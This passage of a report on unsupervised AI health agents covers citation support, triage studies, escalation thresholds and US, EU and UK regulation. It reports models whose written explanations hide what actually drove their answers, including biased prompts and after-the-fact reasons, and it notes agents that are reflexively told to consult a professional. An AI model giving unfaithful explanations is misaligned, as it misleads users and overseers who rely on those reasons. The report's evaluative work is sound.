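| GPT-4.1 mini | 36% | 13% | 29% |

In most failures, the model added something that the quotation did not support. For example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a woman should start low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks of pregnancy to prevent pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. The quotation supported the aspirin and the dose but not the starting date. Less often, a model worded a recommendation more strongly than the guideline did or applied it to a wider group of people. Such changes may do more harm than a missing quotation, because the reader sees a real guideline sentence beside advice that the guideline does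 not give.

The last column is encouraging because it suggests that the stronger models mostly stayed close to the text and merely quoted too little of it. A health agent could run the same search before sending its answer and remove any claim that still lacks support. But this test was easy because the passages contained the answers, and answers to real users' questions may have less support.

A statement can also be well supported by its citation and still be wrong, for example if it accurately quotes an outdated guideline, and a true statement can have a bad citation. Agnoli and colleagues graded the overviews against criteria that physicians had written and found no relationship between their accuracy and how well the citations supported them. Overviews without any citations scored about the same as the rest. One possible explanation is that the model answers mostly from what it learned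 in training and finds matching pages afterwards. If so, readers could learn little from the citations about where the answer came from.

### Written reasons

An agent can also explain its advice in words, which many users would find easier to follow than a log. But a language model generates its explanation the way it generates any other text, and the explanation may leave out what determined the answer. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes experiments in which biased prompts steered models' answers, but the models' explanations never mentioned the bias. Other researchers found that models invented reasons after the fact even with ordinary prompts, at rates that varied widely between models. The experiments on false tool results described earlier found similar gaps between models' stated reasoning and their answers.

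Getting the same answer many times does not show what evidence the answer was based on. In a study of 150 medical exam questions, *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) found that consistency and agreement between answers could hide different or after-the-fact reasoning. It compares this to a student who answers a question correctly but misses the subtle ECG finding that should have decided it. The student will answer wrongly when the ECG changes but the rest of the case looks the same.

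Researchers can test a model's explanation by removing part of the reasoning or input and checking whether the answer changes. *A rubric landscape* describes a study that removed the steps of a model's medical reasoning one at a time and counted a step as a cause only if the answer changed. A step that fails this test may still have mattered if another step contained the same information. Developers can test inputs the same way. If an agent attributes a high heart rate to a recent flight, they can remove the flight from the profile and run the agent again. If the advice stays the same, the flight probably did not determine it. Because the written reason may not be what produced the advice, a trace should store it as part of the message, separate from the record of inputs and rules.

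### Guidelines and individual cases

A guideline can be current and correctly quoted and still give the wrong answer for a particular user, because guidelines mostly rest on average results in groups of people. Abbasian and colleagues note that an average benefit in a trial can combine a large benefit for some people, little benefit for many and harm for a few.

Suppose a guideline recommends a blood thinner for people whose risk of stroke is 4% a year. The drug prevents 60% of strokes, so treating 100 of these people for a year prevents 2.4 strokes. It also causes one serious bleed. Other people have a stroke risk of only 1% a year and a stomach ulcer that raises the drug's added risk of serious bleeding from 1% to 3%. Treating 100 of them for a year would prevent 0.6 strokes and cause three serious bleeds. A good guideline lists the ulcer as a reason for caution, but the agent can apply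 that exception only if the ulcer is in the profile.

For this reason, the link to the rule or judgement should record which guideline conditions the agent checked and which it could not. For example, if someone's old hospital files are not connected, the agent should write "No history of bleeding on record", because "No history of bleeding" might be false.

Sometimes no guideline covers the case, as with the woman whose heart rate rose from 61 to about 70. The rise above her personal baseline is a reason to ask how she feels, but it is not enough to distinguish an infection from three nights of bad sleep. A clinician would ask questions and perhaps examine her. When no guideline supports an agent's threshold, the agent has to state that a developer chose it, or the user may mistake it for an established medical limit.

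### Using the trace

A complete trace supports audits. A developer who learns that version 2.3 of a baseline program contained a bug can find every alert based on its output. Without version numbers, the company could only warn all its users or none. The trace also helps people correct errors, as in the case of the husband's heart rate.

They also let people contest advice if they can see the relevant part. The woman could report the mistake because she could see which nights the alert was based on. Most people will not read a log, so the message should name the readings that mattered and offer a simple way to dispute them. Agnoli and colleagues cite evidence that people rarely check AI Overviews against their sources. Making evidence more visible can do harm if it persuades people who don't check it, as in the earlier experiment where citations made doctors more likely to accept both right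 and wrong advice.

Tracing a recommendation back to its data does not correct errors in the readings themselves. If a loose strap had added 9 beats per minute to each of the woman's heart-rate readings, the log would still contain three unaltered entries from her own watch, a correct calculation, a real study and a rule that worked as intended, so an auditor might find nothing wrong. Catching the error requires a measurement that does not depend on the watch, which she could get by counting her pulse for a minute.

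## Advice and escalation when no clinician checks

The woman in the last example has to decide whether to count her pulse, call a doctor or wait. The agent's message may be the only advice she gets, and no clinician has checked it.

### Google's personal health agent

Google researchers ran one of the largest evaluations of an agent that gives such advice. *The anatomy of a personal health agent* (Heydari, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent, a research prototype with three sub-agents, none of which is an image classifier. A data science agent plans an analysis of the user's wearable data and writes the code for it. A domain expert agent looks up medical evidence and interprets the results, and a health coach agent helps the user set goals. For each question, an orchestrator puts one sub-agent in charge, gives supporting tasks to the others if needed, and saves the user's goals and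 the main findings for later.

The tests drew on WEAR-ME, a dataset of wearable readings, blood tests and questionnaires from 1,165 people. Experts and users spent 1,350 hours on 11 tasks and produced more than 7,000 annotations. The table compares the sub-agents with their underlying Gemini model used alone.

| Measure | Judged by | Gemini alone | Sub-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis plan checks whether there are enough data | Automated rater | 5.3% | 66.5% |
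| Code passes its tests at the first attempt | Test programs | 58.4% | 75.5% |
| Correct answers to medical and coaching exam questions | Answer key | 81.8% | 83.6% |
| Answers rated trustworthy | 17 users | 38.7% | 96.9% |
| Citations in health summaries rated credible | 5 clinicians | 42.7% | 77.6% |
| Health summaries rated useful or very useful | 5 clinicians | 30% | 65% |

The first row matters most for monitoring. Gemini on its own almost never checked whether it had enough data, so it could easily report a trend from a few scattered nights. The data science agent did far better but still lost a third of the marks. WEAR-ME leaves out people who wore their device too little or whose data had many gaps, so ordinary users' records would be a harder test.

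Users' trust rose by 58 points, while accuracy on exam questions rose by less than two. Users rated the two systems about equally on how well their answers fitted the question and the data. Trust and accuracy were measured on different tasks, and better citations may have justified some of the extra trust. But the gap suggests that a developer can make an agent much more convincing without making it much more accurate.

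Experts who reviewed the safety of the domain expert agent's summaries found little or no potential for harm in 83%, mild potential in 15%, and moderate-to-severe potential in 2%. The summaries covered only 30 people, so the 2% may be based on a few judgements. If that rate held for a product that sent monthly summaries to a million people, about 20,000 of them would get one with moderate-to-severe potential for harm each month.

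Heydari and colleagues then compared the complete agent with two simpler systems, one in which the three sub-agents answered independently and one with a single agent. Forty-five users held live conversations with all three systems, and three health experts read the transcripts. Both groups favored the complete agent, but experts did so more strongly. Users ranked it first for overall quality 47% of the time, and experts 67% of the time. On average, users rated it 4.6% higher than the simpler systems, and experts rated it 17.1% higher.

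The users may have rated every system more generously, which would shrink the differences, and there were only three experts. But users are a poor final check on the advice if they barely notice a difference that experts consider large. A company that judged its agent by user ratings might remove an expensive safeguard, see no change in the ratings and conclude that the safeguard did nothing.

The complete agent took an average of 205 seconds per reply, compared with 36 seconds for the single agent, a long wait for someone with chest pain. The tests used Gemini 2 models, which Google has since replaced, although the data science and diagnostic gains also appeared with other companies' models. Users in the live test played WEAR-ME participants with similar conditions, so they were judging advice about someone else's health. No one measured whether the advice improved people's health over time.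 Heydari and colleagues do not present the prototype as a triage system. It responds to symptoms with disclaimers and cautious instructions, and they suggest that later versions detect high-risk questions and hand them to a clinician.

### ChatGPT Health and emergencies

Triage means deciding how urgently someone needs care. An agent under-triages when it advises less urgent care than the case needs, and over-triages when it advises more. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested triage by ChatGPT Health, a product that already answers questions about symptoms. The researchers wrote 60 short patient cases and gave each to the product in 16 versions, which varied details such as the patient's race and sex. ChatGPT Health had to choose between staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24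 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department now.

It under-triaged 33 of 64 emergency responses (52%) and over-triaged 83 of 128 responses about people who could have stayed at home (65%). Most of the over-triaged responses were off by one level, and it sent none of these people to an emergency department. It did better on cases between these two extremes, with 93% correct for those that could wait weeks and 77% for those that needed a doctor within two days.

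The widely reported 52% is a poor estimate of the share of emergencies ChatGPT Health misses. All 64 responses came from four cases covering two conditions, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a supplementary test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis, none of ChatGPT Health's 128 responses under-triaged the emergency.

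*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the 60 cases, but did not test ChatGPT Health itself. The table shows how the format affected results on the four emergency cases.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergency under-triage |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters, with an explanation | 17% |
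| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One of four letters only | 21% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |

In the last row, judges scored every under-triaged answer as "within 24 to 48 hours" on a scale that had no level for same-day care. Many of those answers had told the patient to be seen the same day, and to go to the emergency department if a home test was abnormal or they could not do one. A doctor who reviewed a sample did not think the asthma patient clearly needed an emergency department, so part of the measured error is disagreement between doctors.

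This is a strong objection to the headline figure, but it doesn't show that the advice is safe. Across all the cases, 60% of the free-text answers made the urgency depend on information the model did not have, such as a glucose reading. In a conversation, the patient can supply it. But someone who is confused or very tired may never reply, and then nobody checks whether they need to go to hospital. An agent that gives conditional advice should therefore ask again or escalate if the patient doesn't reply within a set time. If a glucose sensor is already connected, the agent should check the reading itself.

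Under-triage also varies between models. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three general chatbots on questions about breathing problems. Their advice on urgency matched the reference answer or an acceptable alternative in 89% of responses from ChatGPT-5.5, 82% from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 75% from Grok 4.1. On high-risk questions, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 8% of responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%. These under-triage rates are imprecise because each is based on only 50 responses.

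Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote each case with and without objective findings such as vital signs and laboratory results, which makes their study especially relevant to monitoring. Adding the findings cut ChatGPT Health's over-triage of people who could have stayed at home from 95% to 34%. There is no sign that the findings helped it recognise emergencies, which it under-triaged 47% of the time without them and 56% with them, a difference that chance could explain.

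Normal test results may also have suppressed a crisis warning to which they were irrelevant. One case described a 27-year-old man who had considered taking a lot of pills. ChatGPT Health displayed its crisis-line banner in all 16 versions without test results and in none of the 16 that added normal blood tests. A normal thyroid test is not evidence that someone is safe from suicide. A health agent almost always has a few normal readings available, so its crisis rules should run on the user's words alone, before the orchestrator considers anything else. In *Large language models for late-life depression*, ChatGPT gave a complete crisis response in 12 of 30 cases that called for one, Gemini in 8 and Doubao in 4.

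### The same question asked twice

If an agent gives different advice on the same data, at least some of it must be wrong. The columnist who connected ten years of Apple Watch data to an early ChatGPT Health also asked it to grade his heart health. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the first grade was an F, although his doctor considered his risk of a heart attack very low. When he repeated the question, the grade varied between F and B. OpenAI could not reproduce this variation. Anthropic's Claude varied less, from C to B-minus. MedCity News' *WaPo Columnist and CMS Official Provide Dueling Narratives of ChatGPT Health* (2026) contrasts the columnist's account with that of a US health official with a rare disease, who had the opposite experience of the product's accuracy.

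Both people used the version OpenAI offered in January, before it opened the product to all US adults. A letter grade for heart health also has no standard definition, so some of the variation may come from the vague question. More worryingly, ChatGPT repeatedly failed to retain the columnist's age and gender and sometimes left his recent blood tests out of the analysis. A cardiovascular risk estimate can change a great deal when age is missing.

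The test by Ramaswamy and colleagues allows a more systematic comparison, because the medical facts stayed the same across all 16 versions of a case. For the ketoacidosis case that included laboratory results, ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department in 11 versions and a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours in the other five. The versions differed in details such as the patient's race and whether relatives had played down the symptoms, none of which makes ketoacidosis less urgent.

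Consistency does not guarantee safety. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* tested a model on Japanese descriptions of symptoms, with settings that made it give nearly the same answer each time. The model still under-triaged cases with urgent warning signs.

### What people do with the advice

Advice helps only if people give the agent the right information and then act on the answer. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested this in a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant read a medical scenario and chose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly web searches.

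Given the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases and chose the right action in 56%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 35% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 45%. They did worse than the control group at naming conditions and about the same at choosing actions. Both groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

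Some of the loss came from users' first messages, which left out information the model needed in 16 of 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues examined closely. More was lost at the end, because models mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds of conversations but users often did not include it in their answer. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to go for emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

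The models that Bean and colleagues tested are now old, and the participants were imagining symptoms they did not have. A monitoring agent could also fill some of the gaps in what users report. It could detect a fast heart rate without being told, for example, but would still have to ask whether a headache came on suddenly. When the researchers replaced the participants with language models playing patients, the results were better than those with real people and only weakly related to them. Developers who test a health agent only on simulated users will therefore probably overestimate how well it works with real ones.

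Evidence from purpose-built symptom checkers is more favourable. In a study by Cotte and colleagues, summarised by Xi (2026) on the medical news site 2 Minute Medicine, patients were less uncertain after using such a tool and used care more appropriately. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found under-triage rates of 2% to 17%, over-triage rates of 8% to 29%, and no reports of serious adverse events attributable to the tools. However, the studies defined under-triage differently and would have missed any adverse event that nobody followed up. In one of them, 53% of people the tool triaged as emergencies had no emergency visit within 48 hours. Some may have gone elsewhere or recovered, but an agent may still need to follow up after sending its advice.

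### Where to set the threshold

Escalation means passing a case from the system to a clinician or an emergency service. An agent that escalates more readily misses fewer illnesses and causes more unnecessary visits. If p is the probability that the person needs care, M the harm of missing someone who needs it, and V the harm of an unnecessary visit, escalation does less expected harm than waiting when

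p × M > (1 − p) × V, or p > V / (M + V)

Suppose the developers judge a missed illness to be 49 times as harmful as an unnecessary visit. The threshold is then 1/50, or 2%.

Suppose 10,000 people report a worrying symptom and 100 of them need care. The agent estimates the probability at 30% for 200 people, 3% for 800, 0.6% for 2,000 and close to zero for the other 7,000. Its estimates are well calibrated, so the four groups contain 60, 24, 12 and 4 people who need care. The last column of the table adds the two harms, counting each missed illness as 49 visits.

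| Whom the agent escalates | Missed illnesses | Unnecessary visits | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 30% group | 40 | 140 | 2,100 |
| The 30% and 3% groups | 16 | 916 | 1,700 |
| All except the lowest group | 4 | 2,904 | 3,100 |
| Everyone | 0 | 9,900 | 9,900 |

The second policy does the least harm, as the 2% threshold predicts. If a missed illness counted as 200 visits, the third would be best. No calculation can settle the right weight, which depends on the disease, how quickly it gets worse, and how much money, time and worry a visit would involve for this person. Accuracy does not help in choosing a policy either, because telling all 10,000 people to stay at home would be 99% accurate. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six models were 89% accurate on average, but half the cases needed an emergency department, a proportion that would not occur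 in home monitoring.

Most language models have a threshold for sending someone to a professional that nobody chose explicitly, and a change in the prompt can move it. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested 11 models on 269 messages from reconstructed patient conversations, with and without an instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented. Missed care is the share of people needing a professional whom the model did not send to one. Unnecessary care is the share of people not needing a professional whom the model sent to one anyway.

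| Model | Missed care without the instruction | With it | Unnecessary care without the instruction | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 47% | 8% | 16% | 43% |
| GPT-5.5 | 23% | 5% | 43% | 57% |
| Gemini Pro | 79% | 64% | 7% | 15% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6% | 18% | 62% | 35% |

The same instruction made three of these models more cautious and Claude Haiku 4.5 less cautious. A developer who changes a few words to improve the tone of an agent's messages could therefore change how many illnesses the agent misses. The exact figures are less certain because a length limit may have cut off some recommendations, especially in the longer answers that models gave without the instruction.

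**Asking before deciding.** Many of the cases counted as unnecessary care did not yet contain enough information for any decision, and the models should have asked a question. Even with the instruction, they asked in only 34% of such cases. Asking more often would be an easy improvement. In the example above, the agent sends all 800 people in the 3% group to a doctor, though 776 do not need to go. Suppose it first asks about another symptom, which is present in 80% of the ill people and 20% of the others. About 19 ill people and 155 others answer yes, which raises their probability of illness to 11%. Those who answer no have a probability of 0.8%, below the threshold. The question spares about 620 people a visit but misses five more illnesses, so the harm from this group falls from 776 to about 400.

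### Handing over when the agent is unsure

Another approach is to let the agent act alone when it is confident and call a clinician when it is not. *An Agentic LLM Framework for Autonomous Surgical Continuum Monitoring* (Pylarinou, Gortzis and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for heart and lung patients before, during and after surgery. The language model rates its confidence from 0 to 1, and if the score is below 0.75, any action that would change the patient's care goes to a clinician. A missing score counts as zero, a sensible precaution. Some decisions, such as changes to the surgical plan, always go to a clinician. Pylarinou and colleagues acknowledge that the raw score is not a calibrated probability and propose correcting it with data from 94 patients.

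Even if its score were calibrated, an agent deciding whether to escalate would need to consider both the probability of a dangerous explanation and the harm of missing it, however sure it was of a harmless one. An agent that is 90% sure a chest pain is harmless passes the 0.75 test, but the remaining 10% chance of something serious is five times the 2% threshold in the earlier example, so the person should see a doctor.

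The hand-off also fails when the agent is confidently wrong. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases and passes the 200 cases with the lowest confidence to clinicians. If confidence is unrelated to correctness, those 200 cases will contain only about 20 of the errors, and the other 80 or so will go straight to users. The confidence ratings that Dolphin and Knowles collected for skin photos were close to this, since they hardly varied between easy and difficult cases.

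A model can be confidently wrong because it stops gathering information too early. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 20 difficult blood-cancer cases, each in three rounds. The models had to request each test result to see it. They obtained 57% of the available information in the first round and 26% in the last, when they needed genetic results to choose a treatment. Of the first diagnoses that were wrong or only partly right, 66% were still not fully right at the end. The same failure would be dangerous outside cancer care, for example in a home-monitoring agent that settles on "stress" without checking the user's temperature.

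Wrong answers were hard to spot from the models' written reasoning. Among the models whose reasoning Braitsch and colleagues could grade, 91% of explanations met a standard for high-quality clinical reasoning, yet no model in the study scored above 68% overall. Models with better reasoning tended to be more accurate, but one open OpenAI model averaged 8.9 out of 10 for its reasoning and was right only 56% of the time. Newer models may be able to overcome the problem, since Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its first diagnoses that were not fully right.

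Fixed questions can make up for some of this, because an agent must ask them even when its confidence is high. *Multi-agent Self-triage System with Medical Flowcharts* (2025) describes a language model that follows 100 flowcharts from the American Medical Association. In simulated conversations, the model followed the steps correctly 99% of the time. The right flowchart was among its first three choices in 95% of cases, so roughly one person in twenty could end up answering questions about the wrong problem. The system still needs to be tested with real patients, who describe their symptoms less clearly. Even so, a developer can inspect a flowchart and change its thresholds, which is much harder to do with a model's confidence estimates.

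### Earlier care, false reassurance and worry

One argument for letting an agent give advice without a clinician is that people already ask chatbots about their health. Hua and colleagues cite a 2026 poll in which 32% of US adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Among these users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. Questions to Microsoft's Copilot about personal symptoms were more common in the evening and at night, when most clinics are closed. Heydari and colleagues point out that simply referring symptom questions to clinicians may do nothing about the delays that lead people to ask an AI.

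Computing is cheap, but clinicians' time is scarce. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a trial with 9,347 patient visits, the language model that supported clinical officers cost about four US cents per patient. The two-standard-deviation rule described earlier gives a healthy person about eight false alarms a year. If a million people used it and a clinician spent three minutes on each alarm, the reviews would take 400,000 hours a year, the full-time work of about 235 clinicians. In practice, requiring a clinician to read every alert would mean serving far fewer people.

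Whether an agent without review does more good than harm therefore depends on what its users would otherwise have done. Even quite unreliable advice may help someone who would have ignored a fast heartbeat for a month, but advice to wait can only harm someone who would have called a doctor that afternoon. The trial by Bean and colleagues is the best evidence on this comparison. It found that the models neither improved nor worsened people's choice of action on average, though some people may have chosen better and others worse.

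False reassurance is the more dangerous harm, and it has already been described as a risk of Apple's hypertension alerts. It is hard to detect because a falsely reassured person does not seek care, so no clinician sees the missed condition. To limit this risk, an agent should state which conditions it cannot detect and repeat which symptoms need care regardless of the readings.

Worry is more visible. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* notes that web searches for symptoms can already bring up severe or unlikely diseases and intensify health anxiety. The columnist who got an F for his heart wrote that he "freaked out and went for a run". A conversation that adapts to a person's data might calm them better than search results do, or frighten them more because it seems to be about them. Researchers have not settled which effect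 is larger.

User reports on Google's Health Guardian, a set of health-tracking features that includes monthly blood-pressure reports, describe both benefits and drawbacks. Boxall's medical visits found nothing wrong, but he still thinks it was good that his data prompted him to get checked. He was wearing several brands of device at the time, so his visits are weak evidence about Google's features. He complains that almost everything the AI assistants tell him ends in advice to consult a professional. Such advice protects the company, but it leaves the user to decide when a reading is serious enough to act on. Boxall cites a UK poll of 2,000 adults in which 60% had looked at health data from a device and not understood it. Many looked for answers online, and only 28% consulted a medical professional.

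Bad advice from AI also takes up clinicians' time, which the AI was meant to save. Pulse's *ChatGPT failed to spot over 50% of medical emergencies, study finds* reports that Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, warned that family doctors increasingly have to start consultations by correcting wrong information from AI.

### What clinicians catch and what they miss

Clinicians catch errors when they watch closely. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) describes a study in which physicians followed all 98 patients' conversations with a Google chatbot. They never had to stop a conversation for safety reasons, but they corrected or added to as many as six. Without the physicians, up to about one patient in 16 would have finished the conversation with something wrong or missing. The study took place at one hospital, had no comparison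 group and was funded by Google's parent company. It also required a physician for every chat, which no consumer service could afford.

Review after the fact is less reliable. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI help than without it, and the AI alone outperformed them in both cases. In another, doctors with a language model were only slightly better at diagnosis than doctors without one, and the model alone did best. The doctors evidently rejected some correct answers. They can also accept wrong ones, as in the mammogram experiment described earlier, where a false suggestion misled even very experienced radiologists. All of these studies used prepared cases. Human review is probably most useful when the clinician can phone the patient and ask how they feel, because that provides information the agent lacks.

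In the earlier example, even good reviewers would fix few of the 100 errors, because the 200 cases they received contained only 20 of them. If clinicians corrected two-thirds of those 20, they would fix about 13, and about 87 errors would still reach users. Perfect reviewers would fix only seven more. But if the 200 cases included all 100 errors, clinicians who corrected two-thirds would fix about 67.

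Like the language models in the earlier experiments, reviewers should record a judgement before they see the other answer, though this takes longer. Developers should also send reviewers a random sample of the cases that the agent handled alone. A 1% sample would help very few of the users who got wrong advice, but it would show how often the agent is wrong when it is confident, which can't be learned from the cases it escalates.

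## Approval rules and testing of the assembled system

A health agent can give dangerous advice even if a regulator has authorised every module in it. Regulators authorise a device for an intended use, which covers its purpose, its patients and often its operator. Suppose a regulator has authorised a skin classifier for doctors to use on suspicious lesions, as with DermaSensor, and an orchestrator runs the classifier on every mole in a user's photo library. The classifier's positive predictive value would be far lower in this use, which the regulator never assessed.

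Updates cause a second problem, because improving one component can make the whole agent worse. An agent with six components that each change four times a year goes through 24 new configurations a year. Suppose the agent refers anyone whose mole scores above 0.30 to a dermatologist. Version 1 of the classifier overstates risk, scoring moles with a 10% chance of melanoma at 0.35. Version 2 correctly scores them at 0.10. It is better calibrated, ranks moles just as well and would pass any test of the classifier alone. But the agent still uses the 0.30 threshold, so it now tells these users not to worry.

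### Wellness product, decision support or medical device

In the United States, the rules for health software depend on what it does with the data and who receives the result. In January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its two main guidance documents on this without first seeking public comment (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026, *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*). Guidance is not binding, but it shows how the FDA interprets the law.

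FDA does not intend to check whether low-risk products for a healthy lifestyle comply with device rules (*General Wellness*, 2026). Such a product can estimate heart rate variability or blood pressure with a non-invasive sensor, and show trends and personal baselines. It can also suggest that seeing a professional may help, as long as the notice does not name a disease, call the reading abnormal, or include a clinical threshold or treatment advice. FDA states that belonging to this category does not establish that a product is safe or effective.

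The earlier alert about a woman's overnight heart rate would probably not qualify as a wellness notice, because it mentioned infection and told her when to call a doctor. Its developers could make it qualify by deleting both. The rule is reasonable, because a watch that names diseases without validation would frighten many healthy people. But it also gives companies a reason to leave out the emergency symptoms that a falsely reassured user most needs to know.

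Software that advises clinicians can fall outside device law if it meets four conditions, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from sensors or laboratory instruments.
- It works with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
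- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently.

An agent that gives this kind of advice directly to patients fails the third condition whatever data it uses, so it meets the definition of a device. A mole classifier also fails the first condition, because it analyses medical images. An ordinary photograph becomes a medical image when software analyses it for a medical purpose. Similarly, a stream of readings from a glucose sensor is a pattern, although a single laboratory glucose result is just medical information. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) transcribes FDA's examples of devices, which include software that identifies whether a lesion is malignant and software that monitors wearable signals for a heart attack.

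Some devices do not go through FDA review because the agency chooses not to enforce the rules for some low-risk patient software. The guidance refers developers to other policies for details, including an international document on clinical evaluation. FDA had withdrawn its own version of that document three weeks earlier, on 7 January, according to Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026). Developers of patient-facing agents therefore have less official advice on clinical evidence than they had in 2025.

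### Changes after authorisation

A company that changes an authorised device in a way that could affect its safety may have to submit it to FDA again. If the company can foresee the changes, it can describe them in a predetermined change control plan, along with the risks and the tests each change must pass. FDA reviews the plan with the device, and the company can then make those changes without a new submission. The first plans appeared as early as 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), several years before Congress authorised them. FDA has finalised its guidance on plans for AI devices, but a version for medical devices in general was still among its 2026 priorities, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*. Draft guidance on managing AI devices over their whole life has not been finalised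 either.

These plans suit a company that retrains its own classifier better than they suit an orchestrator, because the language model's supplier may decide when the model changes. The developer's contract with that supplier should therefore let the developer keep a fixed version and require notice before that version is withdrawn. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives similar advice. Its author has also proposed rerunning a standard test every night to detect unannounced changes. This would catch large changes in behaviour, but a rare error could go unnoticed for weeks.

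### FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

On 18 August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, including agents. The paper is neither guidance nor draft guidance, and FDA leaves open whether it has the legal authority for the approaches it describes (FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*). FDA received more than 500 comments (RAPS's *GenAI*), which offered competing advice. Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years.

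FDA would evaluate an assembled agent as "the final user-facing device, as configured and intended to be deployed", as Eglovitch (2026) quotes in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, so testing the language model or one module alone would not be enough. The amount of evidence required would depend on how strongly the software directs an action and how much harm a wrong output could do.

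According to Innolitics, adding "talk to your doctor" to a directive output would not make it count as less directive. Innolitics also says that advice to patients may rank as more consequential because patients cannot check it, and that sending everyone to an emergency department would count as a failure. One of the ten proposed test areas it describes covers agents specifically, including whether they recognise errors in their tools and stop for human approval before an irreversible action. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that FDA also asks whether agents need extra oversight because they act in several steps, use outside tools and leave less room for human review.

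Covington points out that FDA's paper does not explain which generative functions count as devices, or how its risk grid relates to the existing device classes. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) objects that a company must define what a device with variable outputs is supposed to do before it can set pass marks. FDA's paper does not discuss this step.

FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product's release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which helps companies obtain clearance, strongly supports this, arguing that a study before release tests only one version in one population. Lenz writes that FDA has been reluctant to make this trade. This trade is a poor one for an agent used without a clinician, because monitoring would miss most of the people the agent falsely reassures unless the company also followed up a random sample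 of users who received no alert.

There is little precedent for approving these agents. Innolitics reports that FDA cleared UpDoc, a device that uses a language model, on 23 December 2025. The model handles the conversation, a fixed protocol makes the decisions, and a clinician supervises. MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way, which could still be true if UpDoc is not yet on sale. This clearance is weak precedent for an agent that chooses its own modules and advises people without a clinician's supervision.

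### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's Medical Device Regulation classifies software by the harm its information could cause. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, which requires review by an outside body. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could lead to surgery or a serious deterioration in health, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Software that monitors vital signs is class IIb if a change in those signs could put the patient in immediate danger.

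The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI in devices that need outside review. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively, which includes understanding its limits, guarding against over-reliance, overriding its output and stopping it. This fits a hospital better than a home, because an organisation that uses a high-risk system (a "deployer") must appoint competent people to oversee it, but people using AI for personal purposes don't count as deployers. An agent sold directly to consumers may therefore have no trained overseer, although its maker must still design it to allow oversight.

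The Act as passed in 2024 set 2 August 2027 as the start date for these duties for AI in medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay to as late as August 2028, and a month later it proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act under which most of the duties would not apply directly. Developers need to check which dates and duties are in force before planning a release. The Act also has its own version of a change plan, under which changes that the maker specified at the first assessment do not require another assessment.

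In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) still applies regulations based on older EU law. These put much medical software in the lowest risk class, which requires no outside review. The government has planned to move higher-risk software into higher classes. In October 2026, US and UK officials discussed their efforts to develop rules better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

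### One app under these rules

Suppose a company sells an app that reads a watch, scores photos of moles and keeps a digital twin of each user. Its functions would probably fall into these categories:

| What the app does | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Shows overnight heart rate against the user's baseline | Wellness product | Usually not a medical device |
| Adds that seeing a professional may help | Wellness product, if it names no disease or clinical threshold | Depends on the stated purpose |
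| Tells the user that an infection is likely and to call a doctor | Device | Device, class IIa or higher |
| Scores a mole for melanoma | Device | Device, class IIa to III |
| Combines the score with family history and advises a visit this week | Device | Device, class IIa to III |

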